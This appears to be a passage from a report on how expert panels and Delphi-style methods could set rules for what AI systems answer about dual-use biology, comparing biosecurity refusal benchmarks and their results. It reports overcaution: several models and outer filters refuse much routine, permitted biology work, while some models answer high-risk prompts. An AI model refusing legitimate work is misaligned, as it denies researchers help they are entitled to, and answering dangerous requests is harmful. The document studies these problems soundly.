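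Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable suggested reporting findings through two channels, a public one for accountability and a protected one for sensitive details. A panel could publish its members' backgrounds, its procedure, the broad categories and the spread of votes, and show the exact items only to vetted reviewers. The reviewers of Mythos 5.1 want a similar arrangement for model assessments, in which an outsider sees all the unpublished data and publishes a conclusion. Anthropic already has some of what this requires. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has sections on choosing external reviewers and on their access, and its *Risk Report* (2026) has one on the scope of redactions.

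### Whether experts should decide at all

A panel's rulings on dual-use questions impose risks on people who never agreed to them. If the panel is too permissive, an attack may harm people who have never used a chatbot, and if it is too strict, patients may wait longer for a treatment. Scientific training doesn't settle how to weigh these risks, so critics can reasonably say that a panel of scientists has no right to decide for everyone else.

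The usual reply is that experts advise and an accountable body decides. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity has advised the American government in this way, as the experts in the nuclear reactor study advised their regulator. This arrangement works only if the advice leaves the accountable body a real choice. A panel that reports only "refuse" has already made the value judgement, and the body above it can do little except approve it. If the panel instead estimates how many beginners an answer would help past a difficult step and how many students a refusal would hold up, someone without a biology degree can weigh the two.

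The reply also requires a body that is accountable to the public, and a company's leadership and board don't meet that requirement very well. A government regulator would, at least in a democracy, but would probably be too slow to rule on every item. It could approve general principles and let panels apply them to particular cases. Experts would then still make value judgements, though smaller ones, and the regulator could overrule them.

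## Running the rounds and combining the ratings

Before a Delphi panel rates anything, its organisers should write down how many rounds it will run, how they will summarise the answers and what will count as agreement. If they decide this after the ratings arrive, they can pick whichever rule gives the result they prefer. They should also test the items on a few people outside the panel to find wording that readers understand differently.

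### From briefing to final ratings

The panel first receives a briefing, so that everyone starts from the same evidence. If the item is help with a failing virus culture, the briefing might cover the trials of novices working with AI, what analysts know about past attempts at misuse, and how often students ask for this kind of help. Preparing the briefing can take longer than all the rounds together. In *The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method User's Manual*, Fitch, Bernstein and colleagues (2001) estimate that a new literature review for a medical panel takes six months or more, and they expect members to spend five to ten hours reading it. Organisers also have to be careful with numbers, since any figure in the briefing can anchor the ratings.

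In the first round, members rate every item alone and give a reason for each rating. Some studies add an open round before this one, in which members suggest issues the organisers have missed.

A member may not know enough to rate an item. *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels* (Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues, 2023) advises against offering "I do not know" as an answer, because members can make a best guess and correct it later. That is sensible when everyone knows the whole subject, but on a mixed panel a clinician's guess about laboratory work would count as much as a virologist's rating. Letting members skip an item and reporting how many answered it, an alternative the guidance also mentions, suits a mixed panel better.

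The organisers then send each member a summary that shows how many people chose each rating, marks the member's own rating, and groups the reasons without names. A virologist who gave the culture item a low rating might read that several colleagues rated it highly because most people who ask are students. In the second round she answers the same question and may keep or change her rating.

The study needs a rule for when to stop. Organisers can fix the number of rounds, stop once ratings barely change from one round to the next, or continue until the panel agrees. Khodyakov and colleagues advise against the last rule, because people in the minority may give in just to finish. Two or three rounds are usually enough. Stopping when ratings are stable lets organisers treat a lasting split as a finding. If four members rate an item 2 and five rate it 8 in each of the first two rounds, a third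 round is unlikely to add much.

### Whether the rounds improve judgement

The best-known review of the evidence, by Gene Rowe and George Wright (1999), found that Delphi groups were more accurate than ordinary discussion groups in five studies, less accurate in one and equally accurate in two. Delphi was also more accurate than averaging the answers of people who had worked alone in twelve studies, less accurate in two and equally accurate in two. The review found no consistent advantage over other structured methods. Many of the experiments used students answering general-knowledge questions, which is very different from virologists judging a hazard.

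Later guidance has added little to this. Khodyakov and colleagues still cite the 1999 review when they call Delphi a best practice for measuring group judgement, though they report criticism that its results are hard to replicate and depend on who sits on the panel. There is fairly good evidence that structured methods work better than free discussion on questions of fact. No experiment can show the same for rulings on what is acceptable, because there is no correct answer to compare them with.

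Ratings usually move closer together between rounds. Fred Woudenberg's 1991 review concluded that this happens mainly because seeing the group's figures puts pressure on members to conform, although organisers like to present it as learning. He also found no evidence that Delphi was more accurate than other methods. Rowe and Wright disagree with him about accuracy, but his point about conformity could hold even if they are right, since a group can become slightly more accurate and much too confident at the same time.

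Suppose nine ratings run from 2 to 9 in the first round and from 5 to 7 in the second, with a median of 6 both times. The panel now looks far more certain, though its central judgement is the same. The narrower range is evidence of agreement if members moved because someone pointed out a relevant fact, but if they moved because they felt exposed, the first round is the better record of what they thought. Organisers can help readers tell the difference by publishing the ratings from every round and asking anyone who changes a rating which argument persuaded them. They could also show members each other's reasons before the ratings, or without them.

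### Four relatives of the Delphi method

The nominal group technique brings everyone into one room. Participants silently write down their ideas, read them out in turn until the list is complete, discuss them, and then rank or rate them individually. This takes a day or less and produces a good list, so it would suit a preliminary workshop. But participants can see whose idea is whose, so seniority can still sway the ratings.

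The policy Delphi, which Murray Turoff described in 1970, keeps the anonymous rounds but tries to map disagreement instead of reducing it. Organisers recruit people with opposed views, sometimes as many as 50, and ask them to rate each option separately for importance, desirability and feasibility, and to say how confident they are in those ratings. On the virus-culture item, the ratings might show that security specialists and teachers agree that the advice would help an attacker only a little, but disagree about whether to accept even that much. A regulator could use that result to see which part of the dispute needs a political decision, but a developer would still need someone to turn it into a rule.

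The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate) collects numerical estimates. Each expert researches the question and privately gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. The group then sees all the estimates and discusses why they differ. Everyone makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these. Discussion can clear up misunderstandings that written comments would not, and the experts don't have to agree.

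Roger Cooke's classical model weights experts by their performance on "seed" questions, which they answer alongside the real ones and whose answers only the organisers know. For each seed question, an expert gives three values that she thinks have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the truth. If she judges her uncertainty perfectly, about 18 of 20 true answers will fall between her lowest and highest values. The model scores how well her record fits the stated percentages and how narrow her ranges are, then multiplies the two scores to get her weight. Experts who do very badly on the first score get no weight.

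Good seed questions exist for some of the relevant facts. For example, organisers could ask how many novices complete the core tasks in a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues, as long as its results haven't been published yet. Other quantities have no observable true value. Lorenz and Fritz point out that the chance that an attacker with given abilities succeeds is a rate under stated assumptions, and the outcome of one attack is compatible with many different rates. Seed questions about novices in a laboratory therefore stand in for questions about attackers, and the weights depend on the assumption that experts who are good at answering the first kind are also good at answering the second.

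Experts' self-rated confidence is a poor substitute for seed questions. Khodyakov and colleagues cite research in which weighting answers by self-rated confidence gave less accurate results than weighting them equally.

Organisers have no correct answers, or even substitutes for them, against which to score experts' rulings on what is acceptable. If they treated a company's past decisions as correct, they would give the most weight to whoever agrees with the company. An analyst who accurately predicts how many novices will succeed deserves extra weight on that number, but her accuracy doesn't justify giving her a larger say in how much risk the public should bear.

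Even when every expert's estimate gets equal weight, organisers must choose how to combine the estimates, and that choice can change the result more than another round would. Suppose four experts put the chance that an answer leads to a successful attack at one in 10,000, and a fifth puts it at one in 100. The median is one in 10,000, but the mean is about one in 480, roughly 21 times higher. Using the median disregards the fifth expert, who may have seen something the others missed, but using the mean lets that expert's estimate largely determine the result even if it was careless. For a risk of mass death, organisers should probably publish both figures and find out why the fifth expert differs.

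### The RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method

Researchers at RAND and the University of California, Los Angeles developed this method in the 1980s because doctors had to decide every day about patients whose exact condition no trial had covered. They called a procedure appropriate if its expected health benefit exceeded its expected harm by a wide enough margin to make it worth doing, leaving cost aside. A panel on AI can ask a similar question about whether a system should give an answer. Its ratings will also combine the size of the risk and its acceptability in one number, so members still need separate factual estimates in their briefing.

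Panels have seven to 15 members, traditionally nine. The organisers send each member the literature review, a list of cases and a definition of every term. Lists for medical panels have ranged from about 200 cases to more than 3,000, though Fitch and colleagues consider anything above 2,000 hard to manage. A practised member rates 150 to 200 cases an hour.

Members rate each case on a scale from 1 to 9. For an AI system, 1 would mean that the expected harms of the proposed answer greatly outweigh its benefits, and 9 that the benefits greatly outweigh the harms. A 5 can mean that benefits and harms are about equal or that the member can't judge. Members rate the cases at home in the first round. The panel then meets for a day or two, and each member gets a sheet showing how everyone voted, with only their own vote marked. A moderator leads a discussion of the cases with widely scattered ratings,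 and members privately rate every case again.

The meeting removes much of Delphi's anonymity. Fitch and colleagues say that a good moderator can largely control the bias this introduces, which is plausible, though they use the method themselves. They see it as a way to detect where experts agree, not to produce consensus.

The median of the final ratings decides the result. A median of 1 to 3 rates the procedure as inappropriate, 4 to 6 as uncertain, and 7 to 9 as appropriate. If the panel disagrees, the case is uncertain whatever its median. With an even number of members, the median can fall between two bands, at 3.5 or 6.5. The usual convention is to round it up, which favours doctors' freedom to operate. A panel on AI that copied this convention would favour answering, so it should choose its rounding rule deliberately.

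Three other features need changing. Medical panels imagine an average patient seeing an average doctor. The average person who asks about a failing virus culture is harmless, but a very rare one is dangerous, so members have to consider everyone who might send the request. The middle band means that the panel is undecided about the answer described in the item. It is easy to mistake for the ruling "general terms only", so members need to rate an outline separately. Finally, a doctor can use her own judgement in an uncertain case, but an AI system has to respond somehow, so someone must make a value judgement about the default for uncertain items.

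Medical panels sometimes add a round on necessity, in which they ask whether it would be wrong not to offer each procedure they have found appropriate. An equivalent round for AI would separate answers a system may give from those it ought to give. Developers could then count a refusal as over-refusal only when the panel had said the system ought to answer.

### A worked example with nine raters

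The ratings in this example are invented. Item A is an anonymous user's request for detailed help making a dangerous virus spread more easily. Item B is the request for help with a failing virus culture, but the organisers forgot to say who is asking. The panel rates a full answer to each.

| Item | Nine ratings, in order | Median | Spread | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 | 2 | 1.0 | 6.10 | Refuse |
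| B | 1, 2, 2, 3, 5, 7, 8, 8, 9 | 5 | 5.2 | 2.35 | Disagreement |
| B, anonymous user | 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3 | 1.6 | 5.65 | Refuse |
| B, verified user | 6, 7, 7, 7, 8, 8, 8, 9, 9 | 8 | 1.0 | 6.10 | Answer |

The spread is the distance between the 30th and 70th percentiles, which leaves out the highest and lowest ratings. With nine ratings in order, the usual spreadsheet formula puts the 30th percentile four-tenths of the way from the third rating to the fourth, and the 70th percentile six-tenths of the way from the sixth to the seventh. For item B the two percentiles are 2.4 and 7.6, so the spread is 5.2.

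The panel disagrees if the spread is larger than a limit:

limit = 2.35 + 1.5 × asymmetry index

The asymmetry index is the distance between 5, the middle of the scale, and the point halfway between the two percentiles. For item B the halfway point is 5, so the index is 0 and the limit is 2.35. For item A the percentiles are 2 and 3, so the halfway point is 2.5, the index is 2.5, and the limit is 2.35 + 3.75 = 6.10.

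The limit is higher for lopsided ratings because ratings scattered between 1 and 5 all lean the same way, while an equally wide scatter around 5 puts people on opposite sides. Rearranging the formula gives a simpler version. A panel that leans towards refusing disagrees when its 70th percentile is above roughly 6, and one that leans towards answering disagrees when its 30th percentile is below roughly 4. *Worked example of the RAND appropriateness method* describes a real case of 28 scores with a median of 2 and a 70th percentile of 6. The spread of 4 just exceeded the limit of 3.85, so the panel had no consensus despite its low median.

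Researchers in Madrid chose the two constants only because those values best reproduced an older rule, under which a panel of nine disagrees if at least three members rate a case from 1 to 3 and at least three rate it from 7 to 9. The newer formula works for a panel of any size and also identifies disagreement in some widely scattered ratings that the older rule missed.

At the meeting, the moderator asks whether people had different users in mind when they rated item B. The low raters had pictured a stranger, and the high raters a university laboratory. The panel then splits the item by user and rates both versions, and the disagreement disappears, as the last two rows show. Fitch and colleagues describe medical panels doing this during the meeting, using circles for one kind of patient and crosses for another on the same sheet. They warn moderators not to split items too quickly, because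 members sometimes find after more discussion that the new distinction wouldn't change their ratings.

The test can overlook a small minority. If seven members rate an item 8 and two rate it 1, the median is 8, the spread is 0 and the result is "answer". Those two may be the only members who know which step usually defeats an attacker. The manual also lists stricter definitions of disagreement from the method's early years. Under one of them, a panel disagrees if at least one member rates a case from 1 to 3 and at least one other rates it from 7 to 9. That would be a reasonable test for items where a mistake could kill many people, although it would let one stubborn member block an answer.

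Organisers should also look for rulings that contradict each other. A panel that gives anonymous users an answer but denies it to verified ones has probably made a mistake. A Spanish heart panel met again to consider 90 possible inconsistencies among about 2,000 cases, and most were borderline cases in which one or two people could have changed the result.

The method's record in medicine gives some reason to trust it. In 1984 a panel rated surgery to clear the neck arteries when only one randomised trial existed. According to Fitch and colleagues, six later trials confirmed its ratings for 44 kinds of case, which covered about 30% of the operations surgeons performed, and refuted none. Results were less reassuring when researchers tested whether different panels would agree, by randomly assigning experts to three panels for each of two procedures. The panels on restoring blood flow to the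 heart agreed well, but those on hysterectomy agreed less than adequately. Fitch and colleagues suspect that the method works best where panels have solid evidence to extend to new cases. AI misuse looks more like hysterectomy in this respect, so a developer should hesitate to rely on a single panel.

### Deciding what counts as agreement

Many Delphi studies use a simpler consensus rule, such as 75% of members giving ratings in the same band. In the worked example, 78% of the ratings for item A fall in the refusing band. For item B, 67% fall in the refusing band when the user is anonymous, and 89% fall in the answering band when the user is verified. Whether these same ratings count as consensus depends on the cut-off. All three cases do at 65%, item A and the verified user case do at 75%, and only the verified user case does at 80%.

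Real studies have the same problem. Khodyakov and colleagues report that when members of the RAND team compared five common kinds of consensus measure, the results ranged from agreement on almost every question to agreement on none. Setting a 75% threshold in advance doesn't make it better than 70% or 80%, but publishing all the ratings lets readers apply their own rule. Some medical panels distinguish shared doubt from disagreement. The scale in *appropriateness rating* has a separate category, "may be appropriate (with disagreement)", for cases in which most members' ratings differ from the median.

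Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, also call the usual cut-offs arbitrary, and they add the members' reasons to the test. Their system uses a five-point scale and has four classes:

| Class | Ratings | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Strong consensus | At least 75% on the same side of the scale | Clearly shared, and apply generally |
| Conditional consensus | Varied | Name the same conditions under which the answer holds |
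| Operational consensus | 67–74% on the same side | The rest have only minor reservations |
| Divergent | No coherent agreement | Impossible to reconcile |

The original version of item B shows why this might help. A percentage rule shows only that the members were split. If they had written that they would help a laboratory but not a stranger, the second class would record that they agreed on a condition.

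Speed and Metwally developed the classes for small panels that work with an AI model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first gave the model public evidence that predated six published expert statements on health topics, and it reproduced 95% of the statements' conclusions. On 20 items about insomnia, its answers agreed in direction with those of six clinicians 95% of the time. Finally, panels of six senior experts, with the model as an additional respondent, rated 143 items on endurance running and 159 on strength and mixed training, and reached consensus on more than 90% of them.

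That figure shows less agreement than it seems to, because varied ratings can still count as conditional consensus. One facilitator classified the reasons and ruled on the doubtful cases, so a different facilitator might have found less agreement. The last study also had only one round, so nobody revised a rating after seeing the others. With only six people, the percentages look more precise than they are. Four out of six is 66.7%, which reaches the operational class only after rounding up, and five out of six is already 83%.

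The conditional class is still useful for identifying items to revise. When members' reasons suggest that they agree on a condition, the organisers can add that condition to the item and ask for new ratings, as the panel did with item B. Members then rate the revised item themselves, so the facilitator doesn't have to infer from their comments whether they agree.

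## Turning expert judgements into tests of AI systems

In the worked example, the panel ruled that an AI system should give detailed help with a failing virus culture to a verified user but refuse it to an anonymous one. To check whether its system follows that ruling, a developer has to send the system real questions. Each question needs an expected response, and someone has to judge whether the system's reply matches it.

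### From a ruling to a test item

Each item needs several questions, because a system may react to the wording of a question instead of its substance. For BioTIER, Marshall and colleagues varied the length, tone and directness of the prompts so that a model couldn't score well just by refusing anything that contained an alarming word. A test also needs questions that fall just outside the ruling, such as why laboratories check virus cultures for contamination, because otherwise a system that refuses everything would get a perfect score.

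The expected response depends on how much the panel allows:

| Panel's ruling | Reply that passes | Reply that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | The requested help | A refusal, or background only |
| General terms | The principle without working details | A bare refusal, or the working details |
| Nothing | A refusal, with or without an explanation | Any help with the request, even an outline |

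BioTIER's main run produced more than 280,000 replies, from 542 prompts put to 52 models ten times each. Few experts would have time to mark that many, so three AI models grade them, checking whether each reply contains the specific content the user asked for. A reply that does counts as an answer, even if it carries warnings, leaves parts out or gets facts wrong. A reply that gives only general background counts as a refusal. BioTIER's "refuse" label therefore merges the last two rows of the table, covering both helpful outlines and outright refusals.

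RefusalBench sorts answers into five grades, including partial help and deflection. Weidener and colleagues found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro openly refused 6% of the benchmark's dual-use prompts and gave partial help with 64%. A test that recorded only whether the model refused would make it look almost unrestricted. But the grade for partial help doesn't show whether the model kept to general terms or only left out a few steps.

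The test also has to cover each kind of user. BioTIER has 149 prompts that its policy allows a system to answer for verified researchers but not for the general public. The published test checks only that the system refuses the general public, so a system could get full marks on these prompts and still refuse every verified researcher who sent them. To test the whole policy, a developer would also have to send the prompts from an account with verified access and check that the system answers them.

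Finally, the tester has to fix the conditions of the test. A result describes one system under one procedure, and changing either can change the score (NTI, 2026). The standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question is one such condition. For RefusalBench, Weidener and colleagues told every model that it was a helpful research assistant in computational biology, then tried four other instructions on 36 of their prompts. The refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 7 percentage points, but those of three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87. A developer's customers often write this instruction themselves, so a system that passes a laboratory test may follow the panel's ruling much less closely in a customer's product.

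### Three sources of labels

Three biology benchmarks from 2026 decide in quite different ways what a system should answer:

| | BioTIER | BioSecBench-Refusal | RefusalBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents | 542 direct questions | 107 research tasks, most with data files | 141 protein-design requests in sets of three, plus 15 controls |
| Reason to answer | Specialists agreed | Published research did similar work | The target is a human protein with no safety flag |
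| Reason to refuse | Specialists agreed | Specialists built a hazard into the task | The target is on an official list or labelled a toxin |
| Tested on | 52 models | 16 pairings of a model with agent software | 19 models |

### BioTIER: labels by consensus

BioTIER comes closest to an expert panel. It has 249 prompts that a system should refuse from everyone (except researchers who test safeguards), 149 that it should answer only for verified researchers, and 144 that it should always answer. Each prompt the 15 specialists wrote went through three rounds of expert review and needed consensus approval. Specialists then wrote more prompts to fill gaps the team found in coverage, and these went through the same review.

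This differs from a Delphi study. Marshall and colleagues describe independent review followed by consensus approval, but no anonymous ratings, summary of the group's reasons or numerical consensus rule. Neither the paper nor its supplement reports how often the specialists agreed before they reached consensus, so readers cannot distinguish a prompt that everyone approved at once from one that a doubtful reviewer accepted in the last round. Prompts on which the specialists never agreed are missing. The paper's agreement figure of about 96% is how often the three AI graders agreed on whether a reply was a refusal.

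All nine members of the team work at SecureBio, and seven of them wrote, reviewed, edited and approved prompts alongside specialists whom the paper thanks but doesn't name. The team developed the risk categories with RAND, two other organisations concerned with catastrophic risk and experts at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Sentinel Bio and Coefficient Giving funded the work, and several AI firms helped with the development costs. According to the paper, the funders had no part in the categories, prompts or analysis and didn't review the manuscript before submission. That is a reasonable safeguard, but the paper doesn't name the AI firms, so readers can't compare the scores of contributing firms' systems with those of others.

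The rate of correct refusals ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Only ten of the 398 prompts in the two restricted sets were refused by every model in at least seven of ten attempts. Most models answered more than 98% of the harmless prompts, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 only 78.7%. These two models were also among the best at refusing restricted prompts.

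SecureBio attributes most of these mistakes to misjudgements of prompts that are close to being risky. The benchmark was designed to find such mistakes, and 60 of its 144 harmless prompts concern sensitive subjects such as virology or the history of biological weapons. The supplement's counts mostly support this explanation. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused 23 of those 60 prompts (38%) and 10 of the 84 on ordinary biology (12%). For Opus 4.7 the shares are 35% and 8%. The problem is worst on sensitive subjects, but a biologist who uses Sonnet 4.6 for ordinary work would still notice the refusals.

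On one topic in the highest-risk set, 36 of the 52 models answered every prompt, and even the most cautious model answered half. The paper calls this a blind spot and withholds the topic's name for safety. Developers can easily share an oversight, so the paper may be right, but the specialists may instead have drawn the line somewhere that almost no developer would. The test can't distinguish between these explanations, because its only evidence that the topic is dangerous is the specialists' own label.

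BioTIER's harmless prompts are also shorter and more conceptual than its restricted ones. Marshall and colleagues say this is mainly because they deliberately cover sensitive subjects at a general level. A model could therefore do fairly well by treating long, practical requests as dangerous and short, conceptual ones as safe, without recognising the hazard.

In July the team repeated the test on four models, five to eight weeks after the first run, with identical prompts and grading:

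| Model | Correct refusals in May | Correct refusals in July | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% | +28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% | −15 |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% | −12 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% | 0 |

The models kept their names, so a customer would have had no obvious sign of the change. In May none of Gemini's refusals came from a filter outside the model, but in July almost all did, which suggests that Google had added one. Scores on the harmless prompts moved by no more than about two points. Gemini's result is good evidence that a developer can refuse many more dangerous requests without refusing more harmless ones, at least of the kind BioTIER contains. It also means that scores need dates, because a model's compliance with the experts' labels can change within weeks while the labels stay the same.

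### BioSecBench-Refusal: labels from published research

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are AI systems that can open files and run software. Fourteen specialists wrote the tasks and reviewed each other's work for accuracy and suitability. They adapted 61 routine tasks from the scientific literature, and each cites a published study in which the task would have been relevant. In one, the agent has to design small proteins that bind a cobra toxin, which resembles work on antivenoms. The other 46 tasks are fictional, and each contains a hazard that becomes clear only when the agent analyses the attached data.

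The agents refused between 7% and 74% of the routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of the hazardous ones. Nearly every agent refused routine work more often than hazardous work, and the two refusal rates were strongly correlated across agents (0.91). Most refusals came from the companies' outer filters, which seem to react to vocabulary. With GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the routine tasks, while the model itself declined only 4%. A panel's rulings on such tasks would make little difference as long as a filter blocked them because of a word like "pathogen".

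A citation is a more open basis for a label than an unrecorded discussion, because anyone can read the study and judge whether the task resembles it. However, a journal's decision to publish a result doesn't settle whether an AI developer should let its system do the work for whoever asks, which is the question put to a panel. Wintermute and colleagues accept this. They claim only that refusing a routine task is stricter than the journals have been, not that a perfect agent would never refuse one. The 74% is therefore a measure of strictness, and it is an error rate only if one assumes that agents should do such work.

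The hazardous tasks test an agent's ability to recognise danger as well as its policy, because even an agent with a very strict policy will carry out a dangerous task if it doesn't notice the danger. To test this ability separately, the team told the agents that a task might raise a biosecurity concern and asked whether they should accept it. An answer on a hazardous task counted as correct only if the agent refused and named at least one risk that a human reviewer had assigned to the task. GPT-5.5 and Grok did so for 14.5% to 19.6% of the hazardous tasks, whereas they refused 13% when simply given the work. The gain is small, and it is uncertain because the filters blocked so many requests that the agents made few real decisions.

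### RefusalBench: labels from official lists

For their main test, Weidener and colleagues replaced expert judgement with fixed rules. Each of the test's 47 sets contains the same kind of protein-design task for three targets. The benign target is a human protein with no safety flag. The borderline target comes from an organism that laboratories handle at the second-highest safety level or that the World Health Organization lists as a priority. The dual-use target either is labelled a toxin in a protein database or comes from an organism that is on the American list of restricted agents or needs the highest safety level. Anyone who applies these rules will get the same labels, whereas different panels might not.

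Because the task stays the same within a set, differences in refusal have little to do with the style of the request. This is the main advantage over BioTIER. The team summarises each model with Youden's J:

J = share of dual-use prompts refused − share of benign prompts refused

A model that refuses every dual-use prompt and no benign ones gets a J of 1, and a model that can't tell them apart gets 0. Kimi K2.6 refused 95.3% of the dual-use prompts but also 91.5% of the benign ones, so its J is only 0.04. Grok 4.20 had the best J in the test, 0.79, because it refused 81.7% of the dual-use prompts and only 3.0% of the benign ones, although it refused fewer than half of all prompts. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 already refused every dual-use prompt, so the additional refusals by the next version, Opus 4.7, were all of benign prompts. The refusal rate on those rose from about 33% to 77%, which lowered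 J from 0.67 to 0.23, even though the new version would look safer if judged only by its total number of refusals.

J is only as reliable as the labels, which describe the target more than the request. Nine of the 47 sets ask for a protein that binds the target, which can be a first step towards a treatment. If the target is a toxin, a refusal counts as a success. BioSecBench-Refusal classes its cobra-toxin task as legitimate research, but the toxin label would put a similar request in RefusalBench's dual-use group, so the two tests would reward opposite responses to nearly the same question. Pannu and colleagues' criticism of lists of named pathogens also applies, because a dangerous request about an unlisted organism would count as benign or wouldn't appear at all.

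The 15 control prompts, which every model should refuse, resemble a panel's items more closely than the dual-use prompts do. Each has a high-risk target, aims to make something more harmful, asks for usable instructions, has no defensive or medical purpose, and is specific enough that a knowledgeable reviewer would expect a refusal. Replacing the dual-use prompts with these controls changes the ranking considerably. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 17% of the dual-use prompts but 96% of the controls, so its J rises from 0.13 to 0.92 and it moves from eighth place to second. Gemini looks careless when scored with the dual-use prompts, but with the controls it looks like a model that helps with research on dangerous organisms and refuses when the aim is plainly harmful, which many biologists would prefer.

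### One model, several refusal rates

The benchmarks also give different refusal rates for the same model on harmless work. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 refused about 21% of BioTIER's harmless prompts and 77% of RefusalBench's. GPT-5.5 refused at most about 2% of BioTIER's and 58% of RefusalBench's. Much of this difference is probably due to what the prompts require. RefusalBench's prompts call for step-by-step design work even when the target is harmless, while most of BioTIER's harmless prompts can be answered with an explanation. SecureBio's conclusion that over-refusal of legitimate science is a minority problem may therefore be true for students but not for protein engineers.

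Kimi K2.6's results are harder to explain. It refused more than nine in ten of RefusalBench's benign prompts but fewer than three in ten of BioTIER's high-risk ones. It would be very odd for one system to help with catastrophic biology and refuse to work on ordinary human proteins. A filter in one of the services the testers used to reach the model could have caused the difference, or the system may have changed between the tests in May and June. Neither paper establishes the cause, and until it is known, neither figure is a safe guide to how Kimi K2.6 behaves.

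### When a test becomes the definition

Developers need a standard to test their models against, and using an existing benchmark is much cheaper than convening a new panel. The *Beam Model Technical Report* scores Beam, a model from the developer Reflection whose weights anyone can download, against BioTIER's policy for general users. Beam correctly refused 64.6% of the restricted prompts, the second-highest share among 13 models, and answered 97.2% of the harmless ones, slightly fewer than any other model. It refused 62.9% of the prompts BioTIER considers worst, which models should not answer for anyone, compared with 67.3% of those that models may answer for verified researchers. This difference doesn't appear in the combined score because the policy for general users restricts both sets.

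The Beam report also shows how much a score can depend on who runs the test. GPT-OSS-120B, an older downloadable model from OpenAI, refused 61.3% of the restricted prompts in Reflection's test and 47.1% in SecureBio's. Both teams used the March 2026 version of the prompts, but Reflection made three attempts per prompt instead of ten and used different AI graders, one of which was GPT-OSS-120B itself. The report doesn't explain the 14-point gap, which is almost as large as GPT-5.5's fall between May and July.

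Labels like these can be used to train a system as well as test it. Reflection trained Beam on its own safety policy, rewarding it for answering requests labelled harmless and for refusing or redirecting those labelled harmful. In one stage of training, refusals of harmful requests rose by 8.3% in relative terms, while answers to harmless ones fell by 10.5%. A later stage reversed most of the fall in harmless answers but also about half of the rise in refusals. When rewards depend on labels, a wrong label trains the system to make the same mistake. SecureBio forbids firms to train on its tests and keeps some tasks private to detect leaks, so its labels should affect training only indirectly, when a developer sees a poor score and tightens its own rules.

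SecureBio also uses BioTIER to help decide what to publish. Under its published principles for assessing AI systems, it withholds hazardous material from its reports. It identifies this material by checking whether it falls within BioTIER's refusal set, by consulting people from universities, civil society and governments, or both. Marshall and colleagues also recommend that developers remove the highest-risk content from training data, and that regulators who require safety tests refer to standard benchmarks. The same labels could then determine which answers chatbots may give, which data models are trained on, what safety organisations publish and what regulators require.

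The consequences of an error differ between these uses. A student who is mistakenly refused an answer can ask her supervisor. Mistakenly deleting material from the training data affects every user of the model, and mistakenly redacting a report prevents other scientists from checking it. The specialists approved prompts for a test of refusals, so a careful panel might want to rate the material again before anyone used the labels for another purpose.

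There are still good reasons to want one standard. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, published in June 2026, says that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or how they compare across models. A shared test would prevent developers from choosing the benchmark on which their systems look best. But an error in the shared labels would spread to every developer at once. Marshall and colleagues warn of such shared blind spots and call for regular revision.

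### Compliance and correctness

A high score means that a system's decisions matched the experts' labels. Suppose experts label 100 prompts and get ten of them wrong. A system that follows every label scores 100% despite making ten bad decisions, while one that makes the right decision every time scores 90%. The test ranks the worse system first, and running it more often or grading it more carefully would only make that result more certain.

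Marshall and colleagues treat their refusal score only as a measure of a model's policy and an upper limit on access to information, since a reply that counts as an answer may be wrong or useless. Wintermute and colleagues argue that no benchmark can prescribe a single correct pattern of refusals, because the acceptable level of risk depends on human values and on who has access to the system. They label each task by risk and subject so that developers can choose their own level of strictness. This avoids presenting one group's values as a fact about biology, but it also means that the test has no failing score and developers can only report how strict their systems are.

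An inexpensive way to check the labels would be to give the same prompts to a second group of specialists who haven't seen the first group's decisions. If the two groups agreed on 90% of the prompts, a score of 96% would not clearly show better judgement than a score of 94%, because the two-point difference between the models would be much smaller than the 10% disagreement between the experts. Close agreement would be reassuring, but both groups might share a mistaken belief about how much an answer helps a beginner. Checking that would require trials with beginners.

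## How chemistry and cyber security change the task

BioTIER, BioSecBench-Refusal and RefusalBench all test biology. A chemistry panel would have more to start from, because an international treaty in force since 1997 lists dangerous substances and gives a principle for judging everything else. A cyber security panel has no such list, and some of the most dangerous answers in its field become harmless within weeks.

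A brief search found no published example of a panel deciding what an AI system may answer about chemistry, although one may exist. It found two expert studies on cyber security, but the experts in both estimated probabilities and did not decide what an AI system may answer.

Researchers have tested AI models on chemistry without such a panel. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that human experts scored 43.3% on a test of hazardous chemical knowledge. Most of the models scored much higher, and Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 79.4%. These scores measure how much a model knows about the subject, but they don't establish who should receive its answers. *Forbidden Science* (2025) examines refusals across biology, chemistry and computer science. It was motivated partly by an apparent case of over-refusal, in which an Anthropic restriction blocked discussion of chemical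 methods for recycling plastic.

### A list and a principle from the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other substances with little or no use except as weapons. Schedule 2 contains chemicals with some commercial uses, and Schedule 3 contains those that industry makes in bulk. The schedules determine what countries must declare and what inspectors routinely check, but they don't define what a chemical weapon is.

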